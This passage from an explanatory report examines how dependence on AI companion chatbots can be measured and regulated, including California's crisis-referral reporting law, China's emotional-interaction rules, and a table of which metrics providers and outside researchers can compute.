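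Outside researchers can test the assistants without reading users' private chats. Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* (2026) reports one such test by Mpathic, a Seattle company. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when risks were subtle or developed over long conversations. Tests like this can reveal a weakness in the product, but they don't measure how many people encounter it.

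### What the law makes companies count

The companion-chatbot law that the California Legislature passed in 2025 requires operators to report annually how many referrals to crisis services they made and to describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include only this information and no personal details, so a company cannot add a dependence figure to it, but may publish one elsewhere.

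A count of referrals has the same weakness as a weekly share. A hundred referrals may come from a hundred people who each had one crisis or from one person who had a hundred. The count also rises when a company gets better at noticing danger, so a high count could reflect a riskier product or better detection. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

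China's rules address dependence directly and apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools without these features. Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of overdependence, and they may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Article 18 requires a provider that finds a user becoming overly dependent to remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the replies come from AI.

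The same article requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies it to all users. Because the rule applies to single sessions, someone who chats for an hour and fifty minutes every night would spend about 670 hours a year with the companion and never see the reminder.

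None of these articles defines overdependence or sets a threshold for it, and the reporting rules don't require providers to report how many users have it. A provider must assess a service's safety when it launches, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment goes to the provincial internet regulator. Article 23 lists what the assessment must cover, including the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, and how the provider handles emergencies. A regulator could ask for a dependence rate under the final item, which covers anything else that deserves attention. As written, though, the rules require a provider to respond to dependence in the individuals it notices, but not to report how many there are.

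### Who can compute what

A provider could compute a relationship-level metric for its whole service if it linked each account's data across weeks, kept the scores of people who leave, and claimed to measure only signs in the chats. Measuring harm would also require knowing how people fare outside the chats, including those who have left, and how they would have fared without the assistant. The table assumes that the judge detects the relevant sign accurately enough, which each evaluator has to test first.

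| Quantity | Provider | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages or weekly users with signs of attachment | Yes | Only among volunteers |
| Share of accounts with signs in many weeks of a year | Yes, if it links weekly scores | Only among volunteers who donate a year of chats |
| New cases per 1,000 user-months | Yes, for accounts opened after scoring began | Only in a group recruited before first use |
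| Effect of a model update on that rate | Yes, if it releases the update to a random half first | No, though tests can compare the two versions' replies |
| Change in users' loneliness | Only among those who answer surveys | Only among those who answer surveys |
| One person's dependence across all assistants | No | Only for volunteers who share every service they use |
| Signs of dependence in chats that users have deleted | Only if it scored them first | No |
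| Share of all a service's users whom it has harmed | No | No |
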